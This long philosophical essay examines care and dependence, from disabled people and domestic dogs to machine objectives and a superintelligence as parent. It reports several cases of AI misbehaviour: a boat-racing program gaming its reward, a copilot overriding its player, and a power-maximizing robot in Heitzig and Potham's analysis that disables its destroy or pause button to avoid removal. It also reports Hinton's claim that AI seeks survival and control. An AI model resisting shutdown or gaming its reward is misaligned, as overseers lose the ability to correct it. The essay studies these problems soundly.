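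The treatment also made her parents' lives easier, so we can infer little about their motives from it, even if they acted purely for her sake. Cases like this are a good reason to involve someone who gains nothing from the decision. In 2007 the hospital acknowledged that it should have obtained a court order before removing her uterus, because the operation sterilized her. The worry behind that law is still current. Wilson, in *Review of Eva Feder Kittay, Learning from My Daughter*, notes several cases in the ten years before the review of doctors sterilizing people who had, or were presumed to have, cognitive disabilities.

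### Animals bred to need us

Sesha's parents did not set out to have a child who would always need them, but people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with and depend on humans. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domestic animals should be treated as fellow citizens. They borrow the idea of dependent agency from work on people with severe intellectual disabilities. A dependent agent has a good of her own and can express it, but she needs someone who knows her well to interpret what she expresses and help her act on it.

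A dog who stops at a fork in the path and pulls to the left has expressed a preference, and an owner who usually goes right can follow her. Over a few weeks he might discover that she likes the river and fears the road with the lorries. On this view she has some self-direction but almost no independence, and the owner can respect her self-direction without being troubled by her dependence. Donaldson and Kymlicka also think animals should have a right to medical care and people to represent their interests in politics, neither of which an owner could withdraw at will.

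The abolitionist philosopher Gary Francione thinks this accepts the original wrong. He believes we should look after the domestic animals that already exist but stop breeding more, and he has lived with rescued dogs himself. Dogs depend on us for when they eat, where they sleep and whether they go out because people bred them to be dependent, for human purposes. Francione also objects that the law treats dogs as property, so the law lets even a kind owner have a healthy dog killed.

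Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that dependence isn't undignified, and that contempt for animals' dependence will sooner or later affect disabled people. They add that a historical wrong doesn't show that its victims' descendants should die out, citing the descendants of enslaved Africans in America, who were owed citizenship there.

Francione can answer the point about disabled people, since one can think it wrong to create a dependent on purpose without thinking less of any dependent who exists. His argument is weaker if dogs don't suffer from needing us, as many apparently don't. Pugs are clearly harmed by having been bred with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. It is also bad for nearly every dog that its safety depends on its owner's character, but a change in the law could reduce that dependence without letting dogs die out.

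### Whether to give a dog a human mind

Nussbaum judges an animal's life by what is normal for its species. A dog should be able to run, sniff and play with other dogs, so being unable to do these things is a loss, but being unable to read is not. Kittay likewise thinks each creature has a dignity suited to its own form of life, so respecting a tiger may mean giving it room to hunt. But if a vet could safely give a dog human intelligence, would a good owner have to accept?

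The Canadian futurist George Dvorsky argued in 2008 that people would have a duty to raise the intelligence of other animals if they could. If he is right, carers should try to make their dependents as capable as themselves whenever they can. An owner who refused a vet's offer to raise his dog's intelligence because he enjoyed having a dog would be like a father who kept his son home from school for the company. If a further treatment could make minds far better than human ones, the duty would seem to extend to that too.

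If Nussbaum is right, the owner owes the dog no such thing and can love it as it is. But using the species as the standard has two problems. Sesha's understanding might be no greater than some animals', yet Nussbaum would cure Sesha and leave the animals alone, because only Sesha falls short of the norm for her species. The norm also depends partly on the carers. People bred dogs to want human company, and if they had bred dogs to be more timid, a timid life would now be normal for a dog. Because carers can lower the standard in this way, it protects dependents poorly against them.

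A third answer is that the treatment wouldn't benefit the dog, because the dog wouldn't survive it. Whoever woke up afterward would perhaps have faint memories of the dog's life, but it might be as accurate to say that the owner had replaced his pet as that he had educated it. A child changes just as much as she grows up, but she changes slowly and takes part in the process. If this is right, caring for someone limits how far one can improve them, and the limit is lower for sudden changes than for gradual ones.

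An owner can't ask the dog beforehand whether it wants the treatment. The owner could ask afterwards, and the dog might be grateful, but the treatment would have produced that gratitude. The dog might also be lonely, as the only creature of its kind. A cautious owner could accept small changes that help the dog do what it already tries to do, such as a device that lets it signal where it hurts. These changes would promote the dog's self-direction without deciding for it that it should want to be a person.

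### Found and made dependence

Writers on care often disagree because they have different dependents in mind. *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* (van der Weele, 2021) finds that some start from infants, who grow out of their dependence, and others from people like Sesha, who don't. Disability activists start from physically disabled adults, who could run their own lives if other people let them. Judith Butler starts from refugees, who depend on governments and strangers for shelter and food.

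In judging a carer, it matters most whether she caused the dependence or it already existed. Sesha's parents did not cause hers, but Mrs Fidget caused her daughter's, or at least maintained it. The nursing-home staff took in residents who were already frail and made some of them frailer. Ashley was already dependent, but her size was the result of treatment. The philosopher Anita Silvers, whom van der Weele quotes, thought that helping relationships tend to create dependence even when nobody plans it, because people who need help learn to "profess incompetence" and be submissive in order to get it. For example, a man who will lose his assistant unless he shows an official every six months how little he can do has a reason not to practise climbing stairs.

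It is fair to ask any carer what she is doing to preserve or enlarge what her dependent can do. A carer who caused the dependence also has to explain why, and a need to be needed, like Mrs Fidget's, is a poor reason. But making someone dependent isn't always wrong. An anaesthetist makes her patient helpless for two hours, with his consent and for his own good. Parents create a dependent whenever they have a child, who can't consent to it, though most children outgrow their dependence. Breeders create dependents who can't consent and won't outgrow it, so they need a better justification than anaesthetists or parents do.

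The distinction blurs when a carer didn't cause the dependence but could end it. Suppose a blind woman's husband reads to her every evening, and he hears of an operation that would probably restore her sight. If he doesn't tell her because he loves their evenings together, he is keeping her dependent from that day on, even if he reads beautifully and never misses a night.

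## Care written as an objective for machines

A blind woman's husband can decide what to tell her without writing down what his help is for, but engineers who build a machine to read to her have to give it a goal it can calculate with. A machine that earns a point for every page it reads aloud will score best if she never hears about an operation that could restore her sight, because she will go on needing it to read to her.

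### Preparing someone for the carer's absence

One proposal comes from the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*. He holds that caring acts maximize a dependent's utility, meaning how well things go for them, at a future point when they have to act alone. Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The cognitive science of caregiving*, describe a simple version with two periods. The carer and the dependent spend the first together, and the dependent spends the second alone. If the carer leaves after day T and the need lasts until day N, one can write the goal as making this total as large as possible on average:

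u(T + 1) + u(T + 2) + … + u(N)

Here u(t) is how well day t goes for the dependent. The days before the carer leaves count only for their effect on later days. Kleiman-Weiner thinks this helps explain why good carers often create chances to learn when they could give a child what he wants, and why they allow some manageable risks.

Most carers also want the first period to go well, so this example counts every day. A man comes home from hospital with a wound that needs a fresh dressing daily for ten days. Each day that a visiting nurse changes the dressing is worth 1. If she teaches him to do it instead, his clumsy attempts are worth 0.5 a day for the first three days, and after that he does it without her, at 0.9 a day. A day with no dressing is worth 0.

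| | Nurse leaves after day six | Nurse stays all ten days |
|---|---|---|
| She changes the dressing herself | 6 | 10 |
| She teaches him and he does it | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Teaching yields 1.5 in the first three days and 6.3 in the other seven. It is better than doing if the nurse leaves after day six, and worse if she stays. A nurse who was certain never to leave would have no reason of this kind to teach. Kleiman-Weiner's own formula counts only the days without her, so with no such days it would not favor either teaching or doing.

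Human carers can rarely be certain that they will stay. The nurse could also teach the man and then go back to changing the dressing herself for as long as she is there. Teaching then loses 1.5, but it gains 3.6 if she leaves after day six, because he can look after himself for the last four days. It is worthwhile if the chance of her leaving is above about 42 percent (1.5 ÷ 3.6). If the wound needed dressing for 10,000 days and she might leave halfway through, a chance of one in 3,000 would be enough. If she is certain to stay, teaching is not worthwhile however long the task lasts.

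A defender of independence could reply that managing his own dressing is good for the man in itself. If the nurse stays for all ten days, teaching falls 2.2 short, and he manages alone on seven days, so each of those days would need to be worth about 0.31 more, almost a third of the value of the dressing. If the ability matters whether or not he uses it, she can teach him and then carry on doing the dressing herself, and about 0.21 a day would be enough. The arithmetic doesn't establish whether independence is worth that much. Kraut would probably say that developing an ability is worth something, while a hedonist would ask whether the man enjoys it.

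Kleiman-Weiner says that for old people, the emphasis shifts from increasing abilities to preserving them. His formula can often explain this even when the old person will never live alone again, because human carers are sometimes away, asleep or ill. A woman who can still get to the bathroom by herself, for example, is better off when her carer is asleep. A machine carer that was always available would also remove this reason for preserving abilities.

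Even a carer with the right goal can take over too soon. Gopnik and colleagues report a study of more than 400 American parents and their preschool children. The parents based their decisions to step in on how able they thought the child was and what they thought the child would gain by trying. They were often wrong about both, and so stepped in when they didn't need to. A machine would have to make the same two estimates.

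### Rewards, inferred goals and ratings

Kleiman-Weiner doesn't think anyone can maximize a dependent's later utility directly, because that would require predicting how every lesson affects a whole life. Engineers have used simpler goals. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes three ways of giving machines a goal, each implying a different relationship between the machine and the person.

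In the first, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the machine points. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game. The program steered its boat off the track and circled a harbour where it could keep collecting bonuses. Children also exploit rewards. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found that she was force-feeding the boy water. A written reward omits whatever its writer forgot, and a person's good is much harder to write down than the goal of a boat race. Christian adds that parents use rewards as a short-term tactic to serve aims that the rewards don't contain.

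In the second approach, the machine watches a person, infers what reward they seem to be pursuing, and pursues it for them. Researchers at Stanford used this method to teach a model helicopter stunts from human pilots' demonstrations. This approach is closer to care because the machine takes on the goals of the person it helps, much as an eighteen-month-old will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. But someone who can't stand up can't demonstrate how he would like to get to the bathroom. The method also leaves out help that nobody asked for, and it gives the machine no reason to refuse a request. If it watched a compulsive gambler, it would infer that he wanted to gamble and would help him do it.

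The third method uses human ratings. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. This took a few hundred choices, made in about an hour. OpenAI then asked paid raters to choose between pieces of text, and this became the basis of ChatGPT. Christian compares the result to giving the answer that a focus group would like best. The method can overlook a particular user's needs in favor of the group's preferences. It can also overlook later effects, because a rater who prefers one explanation of an equation doesn't find out whether it helps a pupil solve the next equation a week later.

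Christian holds that care must include helping people to look after each other and to stop needing care. He illustrates the lack of such help with Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "The Veldt", about a family in a fully automatic house. When the father talks of switching the house off for a while, his son asks whether he would have to tie his own shoes "instead of letting the shoe tier do it". Any of the three methods could produce a shoe tier. A programmer might reward the house for tied shoes, the boy's behaviour shows that he wants them tied, and he would rate the machine highly.

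The three methods also start from goals that people already have. Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, notes that parents raise children who can change or reject their parents' values. She is discussing how humans might raise intelligent machines, but her point also applies to machines that care for humans. A machine that learned a ten-year-old's goals perfectly and served those same goals for the rest of the child's life would be a poor guardian.

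### Counting what a person can bring about

Gopnik and colleagues distinguish between giving people what is good for them, giving them what they think is good for them, and giving them the resources to reach their own goals. For the last of these, engineers have a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. A person's empowerment is the maximum information that their actions can carry about later states of the world:

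E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The person is in situation s and takes actions A, and S′ is the state of the world some steps later. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning the person's actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions, so E measures what they could do rather than what they are likely to do.

If each action has only one possible result, E is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Nina can cycle, so on a Saturday she can be at home, at the shop or at the library, and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Rosa can only be at home, so hers is log₂ 1, or zero. A machine that built Rosa a handcycle would raise her empowerment to 1.6 bits, and it wouldn't need to know whether she likes books.

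*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) first tested this idea in a simulated grid where heavy blocks hemmed a person in and a machine could move them. One machine tried to guess where the person was going. When any square might be the goal, he got there in only half the trials, partly because the machine sometimes put a block on the goal square. He always got there with a machine that increased his empowerment. Guessing worked better when the machine had a short and correct list of possible goals. He then needed 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment machine.

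Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, with the help of an automatic copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent with one whose training also rewarded a rough version of empowerment. The second copilot kept the craft steadier. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing gives up every other place the craft could have come down, so a machine rewarded only for preserving options may never let anyone use them up.

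In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models by training an assistant that suggests code as the user types. They reasoned that when a programmer is writing something predictable, her choices carry little information, so the assistant should write it for her. It should stop where the next line is hard to predict, because she probably has a decision to make there.

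Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one for 15 minutes each, and 78 percent said they would rather use the one that stopped. It made about 208 suggestions per person, while the ordinary assistant made 333 that were about twice as long. Users accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions and 6.2 percent of the ordinary assistant's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. When a language model played the programmer, training the assistant on empowerment roughly tripled the share of difficult problems solved, compared with ordinary training on the same material.

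This assistant seems to respect self-direction, since it leaves the decisions to the programmer. But the routine code a language model can predict may be new to a beginner, who might need to write it a few times to understand it.

### Influence that nobody wants

Empowerment counts all outcomes equally. Suppose a machine can give Rosa either a lamp with 1,024 colours or a vehicle that takes her to any of four places. The lamp gives her ten bits of empowerment and the vehicle two. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that such cases can be arbitrarily extreme. A machine that maximizes empowerment can choose to give a person controls that affect things irrelevant to every goal she might have over controls that would let her reach all of those goals.

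In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) therefore measure power by goals. Their later work cites Sen's capability approach as the inspiration. For each goal a person might have, their machine estimates the probability that she would reach it if she tried. It then adds up the squares of these probabilities and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can reliably reach either of two goals has one bit of power. Someone who has a fifty-fifty chance of each, whatever she does, has minus one bit, because squaring penalizes unreliable options.

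In one experiment, a simulated person in a small grid was separated from her goal by a locked door. A robot was trained to increase her power without knowing what her goal was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. Nobody had programmed those steps. The robot learned to move aside because she had less power while it stood in the doorway.

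*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows that such a machine would also avoid giving people too many options. If people make mistakes when choosing from a long menu, each extra item lowers the chance that they get what they want, so a long enough menu takes away more power than it gives. The machine would also sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, in case the person gave it by mistake. An assistant that maximized empowerment in the original sense would have no reason to do either.

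### Power with the machine and ability without it

All these assistants increase what people can do while the assistant is present. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which Ellis and colleagues build on, compares its assistant to a good parent, who enables a child to make decisions and flourish. But it defines a person's empowerment by how much her actions affect the future "while interacting with the robot". A parent who used this measure would count everything the child could do with the parent's help.

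Suppose a self-driving car can take Rosa to any of 16 places. Her empowerment is four bits with the car and returns to zero without it. A handcycle that takes her to two places besides her home gives her only 1.6 bits, but she keeps those bits if the car breaks down. A machine that maximizes the empowerment she has with its help will offer the car every time. It might even let her handcycle rust, if the car reaches everywhere the handcycle did.

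The trial with programmers doesn't show which kind of power the assistant gave them. They worked without it only for the first 25 minutes, so the trial didn't test whether they had become better or worse at coding alone. Their results with the assistant don't settle this, because the pupils in Turkey whose chatbot gave them answers also did very well before their exam, but not on the exam itself.

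A machine that values people's power can also have a reason to make itself hard to remove. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It will usually leave the pause button enabled but disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently take away the power that its help gives people. The more they rely on that help, the more power they would lose, and if they rely on it enough, the robot may disable the pause button as well. Mrs Fidget could have made the same argument about herself, and it would have been partly true, because her family had no practice at doing without her.

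Heitzig and Potham suggest a remedy equivalent to changing the nurse's chance of leaving. Designers could make the machine plan as if it had some chance of failing at every step. It would then have a reason to avoid plans that leave people helpless without it, and the strength of that reason would depend on the chance the designers choose. If they choose the true failure rate and the machine is extremely reliable, it will still teach people skills they will need for decades, but it may not teach many others. It could also cover the risk of failure by building a second machine. If the designers choose a rate higher than the true one, they give independence extra weight by giving the machine a false estimate. They could do this more openly by adding a term to its objective for what people can do with the machine switched off, but then they would have to specify how much that is worth.

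### Helping one person at another's expense

A machine that gives one person more power may take it from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user in small simulated grids with walls and movable boxes. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if his actions affected what happened next less than they would have with an assistant that moved at random.

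The experiment covered 400 layouts, with four kinds of assistant and two goals. The assistants with the most abilities, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, had both the lowest and the highest rates of disempowering him. They did so in 27 percent of layouts when trained to increase the user's empowerment, and in 96 percent when trained to infer the user's goal and serve it. Those trained to serve the user's goal froze the bystander whenever he moved near the user, probably because he was getting in the way. In one layout he began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left him there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

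When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase both people's empowerment equally, the bystander gained power in about half of the layouts where he had previously lost it, and his power did not change significantly in the rest. The user reached fewer goals. These are tiny artificial worlds, and comparison with a random assistant is only one possible standard. But families can face a similar problem when a mother devotes herself to one child's independence and may give his sister less attention.

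Heitzig and Potham build a concern for fairness into their formula. With the settings they prefer, no gain in power for someone who already has a choice can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. A machine that followed the formula would need information about who else its help affects, but a coding assistant or a self-driving car usually has only one customer.

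### What developers ask of their models

The companies that make the most widely used assistants write down in ordinary language how their models should behave, rather than training them on empowerment alone. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

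This is a standard of self-direction. It lets a busy man leave his coding to Claude for the rest of his life, as Heumann leaves the cooking to her assistant, provided he would agree to this after thinking it over. But Claude has to guess what he would agree to, and if he has talked to Claude every day for five years, Claude may have influenced what he would agree to.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gained a section in October 2025 on respecting people's ties to the real world. The section instructs models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on themselves. The Spec focuses less on people losing skills, but one of its examples touches on this. In it, a company sets up a model as a maths tutor that guides pupils step by step, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep tutoring because the company asked it to, which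 means the pupil could still get the answer from the same model outside the tutoring service.

### What happens in real conversations

We can't know how a model behaves from its rules alone, so researchers have begun to measure its behavior. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used a Claude model to sort about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

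Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations, or around 770 per million, had serious potential to distort someone's beliefs. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and about 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Severe reliance on Claude, one sign that a user was especially at risk, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

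In some of the cases that involved action, people asked Claude to write messages to a partner or relative, sent them nearly word for word, and later said they regretted it. A measure of empowerment would have missed this problem, because a man who can send a well-written message has more options than before, even if he loses self-direction when the message says what he doesn't mean.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with the potential to disempower them than to others. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments, but not when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they still believed them. This matters for Christian's third method, because a company that trained its models only to earn high ratings at the end of each conversation would be rewarding some of the behaviour that its own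 rules forbid.

The study mostly measures potential harm, as judged by a model from the same company, and the researchers had only the conversations, not information about users' lives outside them. Conversations with potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't say why. People may have changed what they asked about, or come to trust Claude more.

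In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) tested models from several companies with messages from simulated users and scored them on six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Overall, the models gave low to moderate support to users' agency, and more capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on not manipulating users' values, so a single overall score could be misleading. Companies have since replaced the models tested, and current ones may score differently.

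Encouraging learning is the habit closest to the claim that care aims at independence, but the test scores what a model writes to simulated users, so it can't measure whether people learn. To find out whether an assistant makes people more able to manage without it, someone would have to take it away for a while and see how well they work. A company could ask volunteers who had used the assistant for six months to do a week's work without it, then compare them with people who had never had it.

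## Whether the models fit a superintelligence and humanity

A company can take an AI assistant away from volunteers for a week and see how they manage, but nobody could easily do that with a superintelligence that ran the power stations and hospitals. People who expect one therefore want to decide beforehand what kind of carer it should be, and several of them have chosen a parent as the model.

### Proposals for a machine parent

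Geoffrey Hinton suggested at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that companies give their AI models "maternal instincts". He expects any clever AI to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so people can't count on remaining in charge of it. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton could think of only one case in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. Hinton said of AI that "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

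Hinton explained the idea more fully that December in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Evolution made mothers unable to bear their babies' crying, and hormones reward them for being kind. Hinton wants engineers to build an equivalent into machines, so that a superintelligence cares more about us than about itself, however limited we are. It could rewrite its own code and stop caring, but he thinks it wouldn't want to. Most mothers, he says, would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know their babies would suffer. If one machine mother went bad, the others would have to restrain it.

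Hinton's proposal is mainly a plan for protecting people. A baby controls its mother in the sense that its crying brings milk, but it has no say in where the family lives or what happens tomorrow. His argument that the machine would keep its instincts doesn't establish what kind of care would last, because Mrs Fidget would also have refused to stop wanting to look after her family.

In Toronto in April 2026, Hinton came closer to describing a parent who raises a child. According to one of his slides, quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our*, the AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". A mother who wanted that would have to do more than keep her baby fed. Someone would still have to judge how limited the potential is, and the case of Mrs Fidget's daughter shows what can happen when the mother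 makes that judgment.

By October, Hinton seemed less sure that the instinct would last. At a festival in Tenerife, he again contrasted an obedient assistant with a mother programmed to look after a helpless baby, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). But EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he questioned whether developers could keep a system protective if it could change its own code.

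Other writers on AI safety have made people's autonomy the machine parent's goal. Such a parent would let people make small mistakes, withdraw its support as they became more competent, and accept that their values might differ from its own. In one illustration, an adult takes a piece of broken glass away from a child in a sandpit but lets the child decide what to build. This parent would raise people as well as protect them, so the proposal depends more than Hinton's does on people being able to grow up.

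### A network that learns to fetch water

Hinton said in November 2025 that work on his idea had not really begun. Balogh (2026) built a small version of it in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. Balogh thinks a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, because it must first learn to care.

In Balogh's simulated world, people sometimes get thirsty, and a "child" network has two steps in which to bring them water. It can instead earn a reward by continuing its own task, which Balogh compares to a child preferring to keep playing a video game. Sometimes the water is poisoned. A "mother" network blocks the child's harmful choices and trains it to judge how much harm each action would lead to. After the mother leaves, a fixed rule, the veto, removes every action the child judges too harmful, whatever its reward. For example, if the water is poisoned and two steps remain,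 the child can only swap it for clean water. Balogh shows that a fixed penalty for harm would be weaker than a veto, since a large enough reward could outweigh it.

The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes after the mother had gone. Balogh proves that a network whose goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to people will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes its designers count as harmful. Care therefore has to come from outside the network's goal. But the guarantees hold only while the veto stays protected, and Balogh has no general result on whether a network would choose to keep it, which was Hinton's question in Tenerife.

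The people in this world never get any better at looking after themselves. An outcome scores 1 if a thirsty person gets clean water or no harm occurs, 0.2 if the water comes too late, and 0 if someone drinks poison. Showing a thirsty woman where the tap is would earn nothing extra. The network could bring her a thousand glasses of water and get a perfect score, and she would still need it as much as she did at the start. Balogh set out to study protection, so this is a limit of the experiment more than a mistake, but it means the experiment doesn't model the half of parenthood that involves raising a child to become independent.

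### What Hinton's critics say

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, agrees and adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee how it will behave when its incentives change. Thagard is surely right about the chemistry, but hormones are how mammals come to care for their young, and there might be other ways. The worry about incentives is harder to answer. Balogh's network did keep bringing water as the reward for ignoring people grew, but only because it couldn't change the veto.

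Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Hinton by proposing simple built-in guardrails, which the website illuminem lists as "submission to humans", "empathy" and basic rules such as not running people over. If these guardrails worked, people would keep their power over the machine, but they could still lose their skills, because a submissive machine would do even simple tasks for them, such as tying their shoes, whenever they told it to.

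The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton about the goal. She wants AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". A baby has dignity but very little agency, so her objection counts against a machine that only protects people, and much less against one that tries to raise them.

Boran objects that the metaphor is sexist, because it treats self-sacrifice as natural in women, and that it distracts from the few companies that decide how AI behaves. She would prefer governance and accountability. She also notes that many people doubt maternal instinct exists. Sara Ruddick's account supports that doubt by describing mothering as work with three conflicting aims. Hinton's machine would mostly serve the first, keeping the child alive.

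Hinton often says that we need AI mothers because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". A child can still leave home at eighteen. Whether humanity could ever leave an AI mother's care depends on how far the comparison holds.

### What each model takes for granted

Each model of care in the earlier sections makes assumptions about the dependent, and some of those assumptions fail when the carer is a superintelligence.

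| Model | What it presupposes | Whether this holds between humans and a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting | The dependent will grow into the same kind of being as the carer | No, for people as they are now |
| Teaching | There is a subject that the pupil can master | For many subjects, but probably not for everything the machine knows |
| Development aid | The recipients are already the donors' equals in kind and lack only means or opportunity | Not for ability, though people may still have equal moral status |
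| Capability approach | Some level of ability or freedom is enough, however far above it the carer stands | For most abilities, but doubtful for protection against the machine's own power |

The parent model fails in two ways. Growing older turns a child into an adult, but it won't turn an adult into a superintelligence. Adults' choices are also already their own. If Schapiro is right that parents have authority because a child's choices aren't yet its own, a superintelligence couldn't gain that authority over adults, however wise it was.

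Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, reverse the roles in the model. They want humans to be the parents, gradually giving up control over a developing AI until it is independent and people have to negotiate with it. The assumption about growth fits much better this way, because the AI might come to match its parents. It would probably then surpass them, and the parents would need looking after. For that later stage, a grown daughter and her ageing father may be a closer match than a mother and baby, because he has run his own life for decades and expects to be consulted, and a good daughter tries not to take over what he can still do.

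The teaching model fits a superintelligence and humanity better. A superintelligence could teach a woman to set a broken arm, and she would then know how to do it, even if the machine knew far more than she did. But if a subject were beyond what humans could learn, the superintelligence would end up doing the whole task itself.

Aid workers could assume that a landless widow was as capable as they were and needed a cow. Colonial guardians wrongly believed they were more capable than the people they ruled, and concluded that this entitled them to rule. A superintelligence that claimed to be more capable than the people in its care would be right by definition. Greater ability still wouldn't entitle it to rule, but people would find it harder to argue with a guardian whose facts were correct.

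Of the four models, only the capability approach doesn't require the dependent to catch up with the carer. Its weak point is freedom, because the minimum power people need to be safe from the machine rises as the machine becomes more powerful.

What care would require therefore depends on whether people could match a superintelligence, only reach a level that is good enough, or do neither.

### If people could become its equals

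In the most hopeful case, people could one day match a superintelligence in ability. Care might then seem to require helping them do it, as a parent helps a child grow up. Aristotle saw a difficulty with such wishes. In Book VIII, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that friendships between unequals, such as a father and son or a ruler and subject, can survive a good deal of inequality. Nobody can state exactly how much, he says, but a god is too far above us to be our friend. He therefore asks whether we really wish our friends the greatest of goods, such as becoming gods, since they would then lose us as friends, and friends are good things to have.

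He answers that anyone who wishes a friend well for the friend's own sake must want him to remain the kind of being he is, so we wish a friend the greatest goods a human being can have. He adds that perhaps we wish him not even all of those, because everyone wishes good things for himself most of all.

Aristotle's puzzle is whether a man would wish his friend to become a god, since the gap between them would end the friendship. Half of this puzzle disappears if the carer is a superintelligence, which is already in the god's position. Raising a person to its own level would close the gap, and on Aristotle's account the two could then be friends for the first time. The superintelligence would have no reason of this sort to hold people back, unless it had come to like being needed.

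A person who became as able as a superintelligence might not be the same person, or a person at all, just as a dog given a human mind might not be the same dog. Aristotle says in the *Ethics* that nobody would choose to have every good thing on condition of first becoming someone else. He could still want a baby to grow up, since he thinks a baby is already on the way to becoming an adult, but humans aren't on the way to becoming gods in that sense. On this view, a carer could love people fully without ever trying to make them its equals.

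A superintelligence could ask us what we want, which an owner can't do with his dog. This difference matters even if, as someone might reply, people have been changing what they are for so long that a medieval peasant would hardly recognize a modern surgeon as the same sort of creature. Some people would accept an offer to become more than human. Others would say they like being human, and a carer that changed them anyway would be overriding their choice for their own good. Keeping the offer secret, as the husband does when he never tells his blind wife about the operation, would be just as bad.

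So where equality is possible, care seems to require an honest offer of it, with time to think and no penalty for refusing. This is more than Aristotle would ask but less than parents do, since they raise children to be independent without giving them the option to refuse.

Even people who accepted might never catch up. Children catch up with their parents partly because the parents have stopped growing. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, and a superintelligence starts out ten times as able as people. If its ability doubles every year and theirs doubles every ten, then after ten years it will be 5,120 times as able as they are. To let them catch up, the machine would have to slow down or share its improvements. A carer that put people first might be willing to, but Hinton expects the good machines to protect us from the bad ones, and a machine that slows down may no longer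 be able to do that.

### If people could only reach a threshold

If people can't become a superintelligence's equals, care can still aim for them to be capable enough. Most adults already meet many of the thresholds that matter. They can plan a week, raise children, argue about politics and keep a hospital running. A superintelligence would need to help those who fall short, but its larger task would be to avoid taking these abilities away from everyone else.

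The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the danger enfeeblement. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that civilization has lasted only because each generation has learned what the one before it knew, which he estimates has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning. Once machines can run everything, people will have much less practical reason to keep doing this. They could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase quoted in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026). Russell doesn't think engineers can prevent this by themselves. He wants a culture that prizes autonomy, agency and ability.

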